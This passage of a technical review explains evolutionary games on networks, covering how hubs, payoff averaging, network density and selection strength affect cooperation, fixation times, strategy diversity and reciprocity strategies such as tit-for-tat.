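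An example shows how hubs help cooperation spread. Let R = 1, S = P = 0 and T = 1.2, and suppose that a hub has 20 neighbours, everyone else has 4, and half of each player's neighbours cooperate. A cooperating hub earns 10, while a defector next to it earns 2.4. Under the Fermi rule with β = 1, the defector copies the hub with probability 0.9995. As more of the hub's neighbours switch to cooperation, its payoff rises towards 20, and the remaining defectors become even more likely to copy it.

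A defecting hub earns 12 at first, so its neighbours copy it too, but each new defector reduces its income. When only two neighbours still cooperate, the hub earns 2.4. If one of these two has three cooperating neighbours, it earns 3, and the hub copies that neighbour with probability 0.65. A cooperating hub, by contrast, earns more as its neighbours copy it.

With this feedback, the starting positions can decide the outcome. Pereda and Muller ran 200 simulations on a scale-free graph with mean degree 16, at a temptation of 1.6 and with every cooperator vigilant. In 57.5% of the runs, more than 80% of players ended up cooperating, and in 41.5%, fewer than 20% did, so the average cooperation level describes almost none of the runs. Cooperation tended to end up high when the hubs started as cooperators and low when they started as defectors.

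Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos (2012), in *From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks*, found that cooperators and defectors in a Prisoner's Dilemma coexisted on networks whose nodes had similar degrees, as in a snowdrift game. On networks with very unequal degrees, the population behaved as if it were playing a stag hunt, where the more common strategy tends to spread.

Averaging payoffs removes most of the hub's advantage. In the example, the cooperating hub's average is 0.5 and the defector's is 0.6, so the defector copies the hub with probability 0.475 instead of 0.9995.

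Simulation results are consistent with this. In Antonioni and Tomassini's simulations, averaging payoffs ended cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemmas and made scale-free networks give results like those of regular random graphs. Cooperation in the snowdrift game returned to about its level in a well-mixed population. *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics* (2009) reports much more cooperation with summed than with averaged payoffs over a wide range of Prisoner's Dilemmas. In the Newman–Watts model, cooperation hardly depended on how unequal the degrees were once players used average payoffs.

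*Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots* (2019) compared networks with 1,000 players and a mean degree of 6. Some players were zealots, who always cooperate. With summed payoffs, scale-free networks raised cooperation considerably in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but only when the zealot fraction exceeded 0.25. With averaged payoffs, cooperation was roughly the same on all the networks. When there were many zealots, random and scale-free graphs still had slightly more cooperation than a well-mixed population in much of the Prisoner's Dilemma range.

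Whether payoffs are summed or averaged can also change the effect of mean degree. Ichinose and Sayama (2014), in *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks*, started with 5,000 defectors and let cooperators appear by mutation. As the mean degree rose from 4 to 16, cooperation fell with summed payoffs but rose with averaged ones, narrowing the gap between them. They suggest that a rare cooperator with few links does better under summed payoffs because it faces fewer defectors, while under averaged payoffs more links improve its chance of finding another cooperator.

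Mean degree made less difference when half the players cooperated at the start. Most of the effects also depended on the mild game. In a donation game, both kinds of payoff led to much less cooperation, and the same trends with mean degree appeared only when the benefit was 11 times the cost.

Ichinose and Sayama also found that, with averaged payoffs, strategies spread mainly from players with few links to players with more. This is probably because extreme averages are more common among players with few neighbours. If half the population cooperates at random, a player with four neighbours has a one in 16 chance that all of them cooperate. For a hub with 20 neighbours, the chance is about one in a million, so its average almost always stays close to the middle.

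Hubs can lose their influence even with summed payoffs if players also conform to their neighbours. In *Public Goods Game on Complex Networks*, Manfredi, Vicario and colleagues (2026) gave 1,000 players a copying rule based on both the payoff gap and conformity, measured as the share of a player's neighbourhood already using the strategy. At mean degree 4, conformity helped cooperation on a ring and made little difference on a ring with a few random shortcuts. On a scale-free network it reduced cooperation, because hubs began to follow their many less successful neighbours. The players did not use the Fermi rule, but adding conformity to that rule would probably affect hubs in the same way.

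### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

A comparison between a complete and a random graph should isolate the effect of the links. If players sum their payoffs, using the same β on both graphs does not do this, because selection is stronger on the denser graph. In the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and β = 0.1, a cooperator on the complete graph of 100 players almost always copies a defector it compares itself with. On a regular graph of degree 6, clustering under weak selection makes the average payoff gap 6, and a gap of that size gives a copying probability of only 0.65. If players average their payoffs instead, the probabilities are nearly equal, at 0.526 on the complete graph and 0.525 on the regular graph.

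The number of players affects how much chance matters, and on a complete graph it also sets the degree. If isolated players are removed from a random graph, the complete graph should have the same number of players as remain. A single random graph may also be unusual, so simulations should use several. Pereda and Muller mostly used one graph for each type and degree, but they reran 111 settings on ten other graphs. The original result differed from the average of the ten by more than 0.1 in only seven settings, all near a transition or where runs split between two outcomes.

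Dividing β by the mean degree is equivalent to averaging payoffs on a regular graph, but not on a random one. On a random graph, a player with nine neighbours still has a larger total payoff than one with three, whereas averaging removes this difference. Running both versions shows how much of a result comes from unequal degrees, and a random regular graph with the same mean degree is a further check. Modellers who sum payoffs also need to fix the zero point, because adding a positive constant to every payoff helps players with more links.

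The selection intensity β should be the same after this adjustment, and the comparison should cover several values of β. A single noise level would not reveal the reversal near K = 0.4 on Vukov and colleagues' graphs.

**Interaction and copying links.** Since play and copying can follow separate networks, as *Bipartite Graphs as Models of Population Structures in Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* sets out, replacing both complete networks with sparse ones makes two changes. Four combinations separate them:

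| Play with | Copy from | What the links can do |
|---|---|---|
| everyone | everyone | nothing: this is the baseline |
| everyone | neighbours | form clusters, but these do not affect payoffs |
| neighbours | everyone | give players different payoffs by chance, without keeping copies next to their source |
| neighbours | neighbours | form clusters that affect who earns more |

The simulations by Zino and colleagues belong in the second row, while most models of cooperation on networks belong in the last. Pereda and Muller's study shows how much it can matter whether two networks coincide, although they separated vigilance from play rather than copying from play. They used random graphs with mean degree 4, let vigilance reach up to four steps away, and set the temptation at 2 and the vigilance threshold at 20%. About 73% of players cooperated when vigilance and play used the same links, but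 almost none did when each had its own random graph.

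## How fast do players converge, and how much diversity survives?

Two networks can lead to the same winning strategy at very different speeds, and one can keep more strategies in use along the way. Without mutation, a finite population has converged when every player uses the same strategy, which is called fixation. With mutation, strategy shares keep fluctuating, so the population has converged when their averages no longer depend on how it started.

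The simplest measure of diversity is the number of strategies left, but it gives a strategy with one holder the same weight as a strategy with eighty. Entropy takes the shares into account. If xi is the share of players using strategy i, the entropy is

H = −Σi xi ln xi

The Shannon entropy of the strategy shares xi, H = −Σxi ln xi, is 0 when everyone holds the same strategy and ln m when m strategies are equally common. Its exponential, exp(H), is an effective number of strategies, meaning the number of equally common strategies that would have the same entropy. Another effective number is 1/Σxi², where Σxi² is the chance that two random draws from the population give the same strategy. If three strategies remain with shares of 80%, 15% and 5%, the effective number is 1.8 by exp(H) and 1.5 by 1/Σxi².

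### Chance and selection on a complete graph

At β = 0, only chance moves the population. The share x of one strategy changes at random from generation to generation, with variance x(1 − x)/N. Let t(x) be the expected number of generations until fixation. One generation of waiting must shorten the expected remaining time by 1, and averaging t over small random changes in x adds half the variance times the second derivative of t. This gives

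x(1 − x)/(2N) × t″(x) = −1, with t(0) = t(1) = 0

and the solution is

t(x) = −2N [x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x)]

The expected time to converge is therefore 2N times the entropy of the starting mix. From an even split, it is 2N ln 2, or about 139 generations for 100 players.

If all N = 100 players start with different strategies, tracing the strategies backwards shows how quickly they disappear. The lines of descent of any two players' strategies merge at a rate of 1/N per generation. With k separate lines there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so the next merger takes 2N/(k(k − 1)) generations on average. Adding these waits shows that about 50 strategies remain after 2 generations, 10 after 18 and 2 after 98. It then takes another 100 generations for one of the last two to disappear, about half the total of 2(N − 1) = 198.

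Selection is much faster. Suppose a strategy always earns 1 more than the others, as defection nearly does in the donation game with c = 1 and averaged payoffs. At β = 1, its share grows as

dx/dt = x(1 − x) tanh(1/2) ≈ 0.46 x(1 − x)

A strategy spreads from 1 player in 100 to 99 in 2 ln(99)/0.46, or about 20 generations. This assumes that it survives the first few generations, when so few players use it that it can die out by chance. A strategy that starts with one player survives this period with probability 0.63.

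Takeover time grows only with the logarithm of N under selection, but with N under random copying. For 10,000 players, selection takes about 40 generations and random copying from an even split takes about 13,900. Raising β beyond a certain point speeds up takeover very little, because each player still looks at only one other player per generation. Even at β = 10, takeover among 100 players takes about 9 generations.

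### How the game changes the time

Altrock and Traulsen (2008), in *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection*, calculated how a game speeds up or delays fixation under the Fermi rule, starting from a single newcomer on a complete graph. They calculated both the average time until the population is uniform again, whichever strategy wins (the unconditional time), and the average over only the cases where the newcomer takes over (the conditional time).

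At β = 0 and N = 100, the unconditional time is about 10 generations and the conditional time is 198. They differ so much because 99 in 100 new strategies disappear, after about 8 generations on average. An observer who sees only the successful strategies would greatly overestimate how long a typical new strategy lasts.

Under weak selection, the conditional time in generations is approximately

2(N − 1) − β(R − S − T + P)(N² + N − 6)/18

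The takeover time depends on the payoffs only through R − S − T + P. In the stag hunt with R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, this equals 2. A lone stag hunter rarely takes over, but when it does, at N = 100 and β = 0.005, it takes about 192 generations, compared with 198 under random copying. In the snowdrift game with T = 4, R = 3, S = 2 and P = 1, the combination equals −2 and the time rises to about 204 generations, because selection pulls the population back towards a mixture.

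In the donation game, R − S − T + P is zero, so weak selection leaves the conditional time unchanged. When the payoff gap is constant, a lone cooperator that takes over needs, at every β, exactly as long on average as a lone defector that takes over. Cooperators take over far less often. The times match because every path from one holder of a strategy to N holders has exactly N − 1 more steps up than down. Reversing the payoff gap therefore multiplies the probability of each such path by the same factor, so their relative likelihoods stay the same.

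This also explains why, as Altrock and Traulsen found, a strategy that earns more than its rival at every stage can still take longer to spread than it would by chance if its lead shrinks as it spreads. To first order, the constant part of the lead doesn't affect the conditional time. Only the shrinkage does, and it acts like the pull towards the middle in a snowdrift game. Under strong selection, the better strategy spreads faster.

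In a large population, the unconditional time depends only on S − P, the newcomer's advantage when nearly everyone else holds the old strategy. An advantage lets the newcomer survive longer, which delays the return to uniformity, and a disadvantage makes it disappear sooner.

Like the weak-selection formula for takeover probabilities, these formulas hold only for very small β, at most on the order of 1/N. Altrock and Traulsen also found that the Moran process takes half as long as the Fermi process when payoffs have no influence, and that its corrections for selection are different.

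### What sparse links do to the speed

On a ring, each player has two neighbours, and a strategy can spread only at the borders of its cluster. The two players at each border revise once per generation on average and look across the border half the time. With a constant lead of 1 at β = 1, the player outside the cluster adopts the leading strategy with probability 0.73 after looking across, and the player inside abandons it with probability 0.27. The border therefore advances by about 0.23 players per generation. With two borders, the cluster needs about 214 generations to cover a ring of 100. This is about ten times as long as on the complete graph, and the time grows in proportion to N.

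The ring slows random copying more. If it starts as two blocks of 50, each block grows or shrinks by one player about once per generation, with equal probability. It takes 50 × 50 = 2,500 generations on average for one block to disappear, compared with 139 on the complete graph.

A random graph behaves differently from a ring because its paths are short. For random copying on a large regular network of degree k, the pair approximation gives a correlation of 1/(k − 1) between neighbours' strategies. Players therefore meet someone with a different strategy only (k − 2)/(k − 1) times as often as on a complete graph, and fixation takes (k − 1)/(k − 2) times as long. For degree 6, this increases the fixation time by a factor of 1.25, from 139 generations to about 173.

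| Network of 100 players | Random copying from an even split | Growth with N | Constant lead of 1 at β = 1, from one holder | Growth with N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 139 generations | N | 20 generations | ln N |
| Random regular graph, degree 6 | about 173 | N | roughly 25 to 30 | ln N |
| Ring | 2,500 (two blocks) | N² | 214 | N |

The range for the favoured strategy on the random graph is a rough estimate. When the players holding the strategy form a tree-like cluster, they have on average at least k − 2 links each to players outside it, compared with k if none of them were neighbours. Early growth should therefore be no more than about 1.5 times slower.

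Results on the voter model support this pattern. In that model, a random player adopts the strategy of a random neighbour, which is Fermi imitation at β = 0 running twice as fast. *Voter model on heterogeneous directed networks* (2025) summarises known results for regular grids of N players, where the time to consensus grows as N² in one dimension, as N ln N in two and as N in three or more. Under random copying, the square lattice is therefore slower than the complete graph only by a factor that grows with ln N. A favoured strategy spreads outwards on the square lattice at a roughly constant speed, so the time it needs to take over should grow with √N.

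Unequal degrees shorten the time. Sood and Redner, in *Voter Model on Heterogeneous Graphs*, found that consensus on a random network takes a time proportional to

N × (mean degree)² / (mean of the squared degrees)

On an Erdős–Rényi graph with mean degree z, this is about N × z/(z + 1), or 0.86 N at mean degree 6. This formula omits the clustering that slows copying on sparse networks. Multiplying by the factor of 1.25 gives about 1.07 N, or roughly 149 generations in the example. At mean degree 4, the same estimate gives about 166 generations. Players with a handful of neighbours each on an Erdős–Rényi graph therefore converge nearly as fast as players on a complete graph, as long as nobody is isolated.

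Players can converge much faster on networks with large hubs. According to *Reality Inspired Voter Models* (2018), strategies first quickly become equally common among players with many links and players with few, and chance then slowly drives the whole population to consensus. Hubs influence so many players that chance events at them move the whole population, and the time to consensus grows more slowly than the number of players, N, when the number of links per player varies enough.

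### Diversity with a steady supply of new strategies

When players also invent strategies, slower spreading leads to more lasting diversity. If each update introduces a new strategy with probability μ = 0.01 and players otherwise copy at random, two players hold the same strategy when their strategies trace back to a common source without a mutation on the way. Tracing back to that source takes an average of about 100 generations on a complete graph of 100 players and about 1,700 on a ring of the same size.

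The effective number of strategies, measured by the matching chance, is close to 1 + 2Nμ = 3 on the complete graph, about 3.5 on a random regular graph of degree 6, and about 10 on the ring. The random graph adds little diversity for the same reason it adds little delay.

On a ring, however, a single measure of diversity for the whole population can miss how similar neighbours are. Neighbours on this ring match about 82% of the time, but two players picked at random match only about 9% of the time. On the complete graph, both figures are 33%. The ring therefore has the most diverse population, even though its players see the least diversity among their neighbours. If players learn from differences between their neighbours, local diversity matters as well as diversity across the population.

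### Games that keep a mixture

The calculations so far cover random copying or a strategy that always earns more than its rival. In the snowdrift game, each strategy earns more when it is rare, and the effect of the network reverses.

*On the Imitation Strategy for Games on Graphs* (Cooper, Dyer and Mohanaraj, 2011) proves how long such games take to converge on rings and complete graphs. All players update at the same time, using proportional imitation. The games are the Prisoner's Dilemma, the stag hunt, the snowdrift game and the harmony game, where cooperating is always best.

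On the ring, all four games quickly end with everyone using the same strategy, unless the payoffs produce exact ties. At the edge of a long cluster, a cooperator earns R + S from its two neighbours and a defector earns T + P. The border moves towards whoever earns less. In a Prisoner's Dilemma the cooperator always earns less, because T is greater than R and P is greater than S. In the snowdrift game with b = 3 and c = 1, R + S is 4.5 and T + P is 3, so cooperation takes over the ring. With b = 1.2 and c = 1, the sums are 0.9 and 1.2, so defection takes over.

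The proofs rely on the fact that copying on a ring never creates new clusters. A player can only adopt a neighbor's strategy, so existing clusters grow, shrink, merge or vanish. From a random start, the longest cluster of the losing strategy has a length proportional to ln N. If clusters of the losing strategy always shrink, convergence takes time of order ln N. In some games, a lone defector between cooperators can first grow into a small group, and Cooper and colleagues prove only that convergence then takes time at most proportional to N.

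On the complete graph, three of the four games also finish quickly, but the snowdrift game does not. Within a time of order ln N, the number of cooperators comes close to the point where both strategies earn the same, and it then stays near that point for a time exponential in N. Cooper and colleagues show that the mixture lasts forever only when this balance point is a whole number of cooperators. The population then freezes, because players with equal earnings never copy each other under their rule. In one of their examples, with 100 players, R = 1, P = 0, T = 1.5 and S = 0.5, the balance point is 49 cooperators. Previous simulation studies had concluded that the mixture lasts forever without this condition.

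The Fermi rule has no such frozen states, because players with equal payoffs copy each other half the time, but it shares the exponential delay. In the snowdrift game with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, averaged over each player's games, the waiting time grows roughly as exp(βN/4). Going from 100 to 200 players multiplies it by about 70 billion at β = 1 but only by about 12 at β = 0.1, so the mixture is much less durable when copying is noisy.

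The results for rings hold with near certainty only for large N. Cooper and colleagues also simulated rings of 100 players. When a tenth of the players started as cooperators, some games that cooperation should win ended in full cooperation only about 60% of the time, because the starting population often had no large enough cluster of cooperators. When a quarter started as cooperators, cooperation won in more than 98% of runs. In some of these games, a block of four cooperators can never disappear, but a lone cooperator always does. Much of the theory measures a strategy's success by the chance that a single newcomer takes over, which would be zero here even though cooperation nearly always wins from a mixed start.

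### Rock-paper-scissors

When three strategies beat one another in a cycle, a sparse network can preserve diversity that a complete graph loses. Consider rock-paper-scissors, where a win pays 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. On a very large complete graph under weak selection, the shares of the three strategies cycle endlessly and their product stays constant. In a finite population of N players, chance reduces the expected product by a fraction 3/N per generation. With 100 players, it falls 3% per generation and halves about every 23 generations, until one strategy dies out. If rock dies out, for example, scissors always earns about 1 more than paper, and at β = 1 it takes over within about 20 generations.

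On a square lattice, the strategies form patches that move as rock spreads into scissors, paper into rock, and scissors into paper. Different regions are at different stages of this cycle, so their swings cancel out and the overall shares stay near one third each. If rock vanishes from one region, it still exists in others and can spread back.

In 2004, György Szabó, Attila Szolnoki and Rudolf Izsák tested networks between these extremes. They replaced some links in a square lattice with random ones, keeping each player's number of neighbours the same. Once the share of random links passed a threshold, the whole population began to oscillate together, with each strategy in turn becoming common and then rare. Random links probably synchronise distant regions by letting a wave of one strategy reach any part of the network within a few imitation steps.

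When the random partners were fixed, the oscillation settled into a cycle of stable size, so all three strategies survived in a large population. When players drew temporary random partners often enough, the swings grew until one strategy took over the whole network. A fixed random graph is therefore an intermediate case that keeps all three strategies, but their shares vary so widely that a small population could lose one by chance. Players in this model copied whichever neighbour's strategy beat their own, without comparing total payoffs. Under the Fermi rule at low β, noise may change where the oscillations begin.

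Bacteria show the same contrast. In 2002, Benjamin Kerr and colleagues grew three strains of *Escherichia coli* that outcompete one another in a cycle. All three persisted on an undisturbed surface, but only one survived in a well-mixed flask. The experiment supports the effect of local interaction, but it does not test imitation because the strains spread by reproduction.

### Does slower copying find better solutions?

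Diversity also matters when players are trying to solve a problem, because a group that agrees too early stops searching. *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise* (Lazer and Friedman, 2007) simulated this with 100 agents, each holding a solution made up of 20 yes-or-no choices. The value of each choice depended on five others, which creates many local peaks, or solutions that no single change can improve. In each round, an agent copied its most successful neighbour if that neighbour was doing better. Otherwise, it tried changing one of its own choices and kept the change if it helped.

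Groups on well-connected networks improved faster at first but ended with worse solutions. On a complete graph, everyone soon adopted the best early solution and got stuck on it. On a sparse network, such as a line, good solutions spread slowly, so other parts of the group had time to find better ones.

Winter Mason and Duncan Watts reported the opposite in *Collaborative Learning in Networks* (2012). In 256 online experiments, groups of 16 people searched a map for the best place to drill for oil. Each person saw where their network neighbours had drilled and how much those neighbours had earned. Everyone had three neighbours in all eight networks tested, so the networks had the same number of links but differed in how the links were arranged and how long the paths were. Groups on networks with short paths earned more, and their members also explored more.

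The experiment is a poor test of mean degree because every group had the same number of links. Still, short paths should have hurt these groups if Lazer and Friedman's explanation applied to them. The disagreement most plausibly arose because people did not copy the way the simulated agents did.

Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, produced both results with one model. They placed 100 agents on ten networks, including a complete graph, a lattice and the eight networks from Mason and Watts's experiment. Each agent looked at the solutions of three contacts and considered either the best or the most common one. It adopted that solution only if it beat its own, and otherwise tried changing one choice in its own solution. On complex problems, networks with long paths did better when agents followed the best contact,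 while networks with short paths did better when agents followed the majority.

Following the majority slows the spread of any single discovery, since one successful neighbour is not enough to make it the most common choice. A network with short paths then helps good solutions spread without making everyone agree too soon. Barkoczi and Galesic note that Mason and Watts's participants were disproportionately likely to copy a solution that two or three of their neighbours shared. They could not observe the participants' rules, so this explanation is likely but undemonstrated.

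In *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) ran 16 competitions in which groups of data scientists worked on statistical modelling problems. The experiment controlled the imitation rule, so participants adopted a solution only if it was better. Groups on inefficient networks, where information spreads slowly, found better solutions in every trial, which supports Lazer and Friedman's simulations.

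Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson (2025), in *Copy or collaborate*, offer another explanation. Their agents could either copy their best neighbour or ask neighbours with different skills what next steps those neighbours could see. Groups of 16 did better on a line than on a complete graph when agents only copied, and worse when they only collaborated. Adding random links to the line lowered the group's average performance under copying and raised it under collaboration. This test does vary the number of links, but it fits Mason and Watts's experiment less well, because participants in that experiment saw only past choices and earnings.

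Akçakır and colleagues also found that copying raised the average quality of solutions but lowered the quality of the best one anyone in the group reached, compared with agents working alone. A sparse network reduces this loss. The loss matters more when the group needs one excellent solution than when it needs good results from every member.

Later simulations suggest that sparse networks cannot make up for too little independent exploration. Xi and Toyokawa (2025), in *Collective Behavior Emerging from Social Learning Strategies and Network Structures*, simulated 50 agents choosing repeatedly between two options with uncertain rewards. The agents were arranged in rings with between 2 and 49 neighbours each, and they learned from their own rewards and followed the majority of their neighbours. As the number of neighbours rose, groups more often divided into those that settled on the better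 option and those that settled on the worse one. Sparse networks reduced this herding only when agents relied moderately on others and kept exploring.

The apparent conflict with Barkoczi and Galesic, whose majority-followers did better on networks with short paths, may come from a difference in what the agents knew. Barkoczi and Galesic's agents could check whether a popular solution was better before adopting it. Xi and Toyokawa's agents saw their neighbours' choices but not their payoffs, so they had no such check against following a popular mistake.

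How often agents copy matters, as does whom they copy. In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) simulated research teams on connected Erdős–Rényi graphs. When teams copied their best neighbour more often, they made faster early gains but explored less in the long run. Similar concerns about lost diversity arise for groups of language-model agents.

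None of these studies used the Fermi function. A Fermi player looks at one random neighbour, so a good solution spreads slowly even on a complete graph. A random graph would therefore give the group only a little more time to search. A ring would give it about ten times as long, but many players would have poor solutions for most of that time.

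## What changes when the strategies copied are for repeated games?

Neighbours on a fixed network play each other repeatedly, so a player can base its next move on what the other did before. Models of such games use two time scales. On the fast one, each linked pair plays many rounds with fixed strategies. On the slow one, a player compares its payoff from all those games with that of a role model and, with the Fermi probability, copies the role model's entire strategy.

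Because strategies change so slowly, modellers can calculate each strategy's average payoff against every other strategy and put these averages into an ordinary payoff table. If the game continues after each round with probability δ, it lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, or ten rounds at δ = 0.9. Multiplying the expected total payoff by 1 − δ gives the payoff per round. Under the Fermi rule, using totals over ten rounds instead of per-round payoffs is like raising β tenfold.

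The models also assume that a copier acquires the other player's actual strategy, although it could see only that player's moves. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) note in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* that several standard strategies routinely prescribe the same moves over ten rounds.

### Strategies that remember one round

A memory-one strategy consists of a first move and four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

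| Strategy | Both cooperated | Only I cooperated | Only the other cooperated | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate (ALLC) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect (ALLD) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat (TFT) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) | 1 | q | 1 | q |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first four are also reactive strategies, which respond only to the other player's last move. Two numbers describe each one: p, the chance of cooperating after the other player cooperated, and q, the chance of cooperating after the other player defected.

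Tit-for-tat (TFT) handles mistakes badly. If one of two TFT players defects by accident, the other retaliates, and they take turns defecting until another mistake changes the pattern. In a very long game with occasional mistakes, all four combinations of cooperation and defection become equally common. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, each player then earns an average of 1 per round, instead of the 2 they would earn if both always cooperated.

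GTFT ends such feuds by forgiving a defection with probability q, but ALLD can exploit it if q is too high. In an endless game, ALLD earns bq per round against GTFT, while two GTFT players earn b − c each, so q has to stay below 1 − c/b. This limit is 2/3 for b = 3 and c = 1.

Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one. Two such players recover from a mistake in two rounds, because both defect once, get a bad payoff, and return to cooperation. Against ALLD, though, the strategy cooperates every second round, which gives ALLD an average of b/2 per round. Win-stay, lose-shift therefore resists invasion by ALLD only if the b − c that two of its players earn together is larger than b/2, so the benefit must be more than twice the cost.

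### Tit-for-tat against steady defection

In a donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and a 0.9 chance of another round, two TFT players cooperate throughout. A TFT player who meets ALLD loses 1 in the first round and nothing afterwards, and the game lasts ten rounds on average.

| Payoff per round | Against TFT | Against ALLD |
|---|---|---|
| TFT | 2 | −0.1 |
| ALLD | 0.3 | 0 |

On a complete graph of 100 players, i of whom play TFT and the rest ALLD, each TFT player earns a total of 2(i − 1) − 0.1(100 − i) and each ALLD player earns 0.3i. Defectors earn more when there are six TFT players (1.8 against 0.6), but TFT players earn more once there are seven (2.7 against 2.1) or more. The premise of *The Cooperation Ceiling* that defectors always earn more doesn't hold in this repeated game, so repetition can raise cooperation above one half even among Fermi players who can all copy each other.

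The hard part for TFT is growing from one player to seven. With payoffs averaged over partners and β = 1, the fixation formula gives a lone TFT player a 4.7% chance of taking over, compared with 1% under random copying. At β = 10 the chance falls to 0.5%, because players then rarely copy someone who earns less, and the first few TFT players earn less. A lone ALLD player almost never takes over a TFT population at either value of β.

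On a network where everyone has six neighbours, TFT needs only two players to out-earn ALLD, rather than seven, provided that the two are linked. Copying ensures that they are, because players copy their neighbours. A lone TFT player earns −0.6 in total, while its ALLD neighbours each earn 0.3. Two linked TFT players each earn 2 − 5 × 0.1 = 1.5, while an ALLD neighbour of one of them earns 0.3. At β = 1, that neighbour copies TFT with probability 0.77.

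Summing payoffs exaggerates the contrast, because losses to 99 partners add up on the complete graph. With averaged payoffs, a lone TFT player trails on both networks, by 0.15 on the sparse network and 0.10 on the complete graph. A pair leads by 0.2 on the sparse network but still trails by 0.08 on the complete graph.

### How many neighbours reciprocity can stand

The pair is also the typical case. Under pair approximation, a rare TFT player next to a defector has on average one TFT neighbour, whatever the degree k. It therefore earns 2 − 0.1(k − 1), against 0.3 for the defector, and is ahead as long as k is below 18. The same steps for any b, c and δ give the condition

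b/c > 1 + k(1 − δ)/δ

Ohtsuki and Nowak (2007) reached this result in *Direct reciprocity on graphs* by applying their replicator equation for regular networks to TFT and ALLD. When this result holds, selection favours TFT, however rare. The table gives the benefit-to-cost ratio that TFT needs under pairwise comparison.

| Chance of another round | Degree 3 | Degree 10 | Degree 100 | Large complete graph |
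|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 28 | 91 | 901 | never |
| 0.5 | 4 | 11 | 101 | never |
| 0.9 | 1.33 | 2.11 | 12.11 | never |

As in the snowdrift game, the network amplifies the advantage that one of two strategies would have in a well-mixed population. In the one-shot game, ALLD always has this advantage. In the repeated game at δ = 0.9, TFT has it when b/c exceeds 1.22, and TFT then spreads more easily when players have fewer neighbours.

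Below that point, the network makes reciprocity harder to sustain. An established TFT population resists rare defectors when b/c is above 1.11 on the complete graph, but b/c must be above 1.17 at degree 3. The gap between these thresholds is narrow when games are long and much wider when they are short.

The equation assumes weak selection, but the result does not seem to depend on it. Ohtsuki and Nowak cite earlier work by Mayuko Nakamaru and colleagues, who studied TFT and ALLD on lattices without that assumption and also found that TFT can invade a population of defectors, though their players did not use the Fermi rule. In *Direct Reciprocity in Spatial Populations Enhances R-Reciprocity As Well As ST-Reciprocity*, Miyaji, Tanimoto and colleagues (2013) had players who remembered one round play many kinds of two-player games in a spatial population. Cooperation rose across all the games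 and prevailed even in severe Prisoner's Dilemmas.

Dense networks also make it harder to keep track of partners. Ohtsuki and Nowak modelled this by making a TFT player more likely to make the wrong move the more partners it had. In one case, the chance of error reached one in four at ten partners and approached one in two beyond that. With these errors, a lone TFT player in an endless game did better than chance only if b/c exceeded 1.7 with 3 partners, 3.7 with 10 and 31 with 100.

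*Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* studies a related problem, in which a player's experience in one game affects its move in another. For instance, a player may defect against one neighbour because a different neighbour defected against it. This crosstalk harms cooperation more in densely connected groups, and tit-for-tat cannot counteract it, so cooperation needs more forgiving strategies.

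### Rare mutation and the cycle of three strategies

With more than two strategies, an exact calculation would have to track every possible mix of strategies in the population. The rare-mutation method avoids this by assuming that new strategies appear so rarely that each one either takes over or disappears before the next arrives. Nearly all the time, then, everyone uses the same strategy, and occasionally the whole population switches to another.

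The probability of a jump from strategy A to strategy B is the probability that a mutation produces B, multiplied by the probability that a single B player takes over a population of A players. The fixation formula gives the second probability for every pair of strategies. The population's share of time at each strategy is then set so that jumps into that strategy balance jumps out of it. Average cooperation is the average of how much each strategy cooperates with its own kind, weighted by these shares. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* describes how this method makes the shares numerically exact for any finite set of strategies.

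For ALLC, ALLD and TFT in the running example, with 100 players on a complete graph, averaged payoffs and β = 1, the important jumps form a cycle:

- **From TFT to ALLC.** The two strategies earn the same, so a lone ALLC player takes over by chance, with probability 1%. A TFT population survives about 200 mutations before this happens.
- **From ALLC to ALLD.** Nothing now punishes defection. A lone defector takes over with probability 64%, so the ALLC phase lasts about three mutations.
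- **From ALLD to TFT.** A lone TFT player takes over with probability 4.7%, and the wait is about 43 mutations.

The selection intensity decides how long the population stays in each phase.

| β | Time in ALLD | Time in TFT | Time in ALLC | Average cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 24% | 70% | 6% | 76% |
| 1 | 17% | 82% | 1% | 83% |
| 10 | 65% | 35% | under 1% | 35% |

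Some selection protects TFT from defectors, but strong selection stops it from getting its first few followers. Summing payoffs over 99 partners at β = 0.1 makes the effective selection strength close to that in the bottom row.

Han and colleagues found a similar effect with the Fermi rule and four strategies, these three plus win-stay, lose-shift. They kept β fixed and multiplied all the payoffs instead, and ALLD took over almost completely when payoffs were large. In all 80 parameter settings they tried, ALLD prevailed for a larger share of the time at the largest payoffs than at the smallest.

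In the row for β = 0, copying is random, and cooperation is still 67% because two of the three strategies cooperate with their own kind. The strategy set is therefore biased towards cooperation, and a result of 60% would mean that selection works against cooperation. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* recommends, as its first principle, using an unbiased set of equally complex strategies.

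The method also requires mutation to be very rare. A takeover by pure chance lasts about 200 generations among 100 players, so mutations must be much rarer than one in 20,000 updates for the population to be uniform when the next mutation arrives. People surely try new things more often. Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, found that strategies with one round of memory, which normally need a benefit of more than twice the cost to reach high cooperation, needed a benefit only slightly above the cost at intermediate mutation rates. This is partly because the diversity that mutation creates makes a population of defectors easier to invade.

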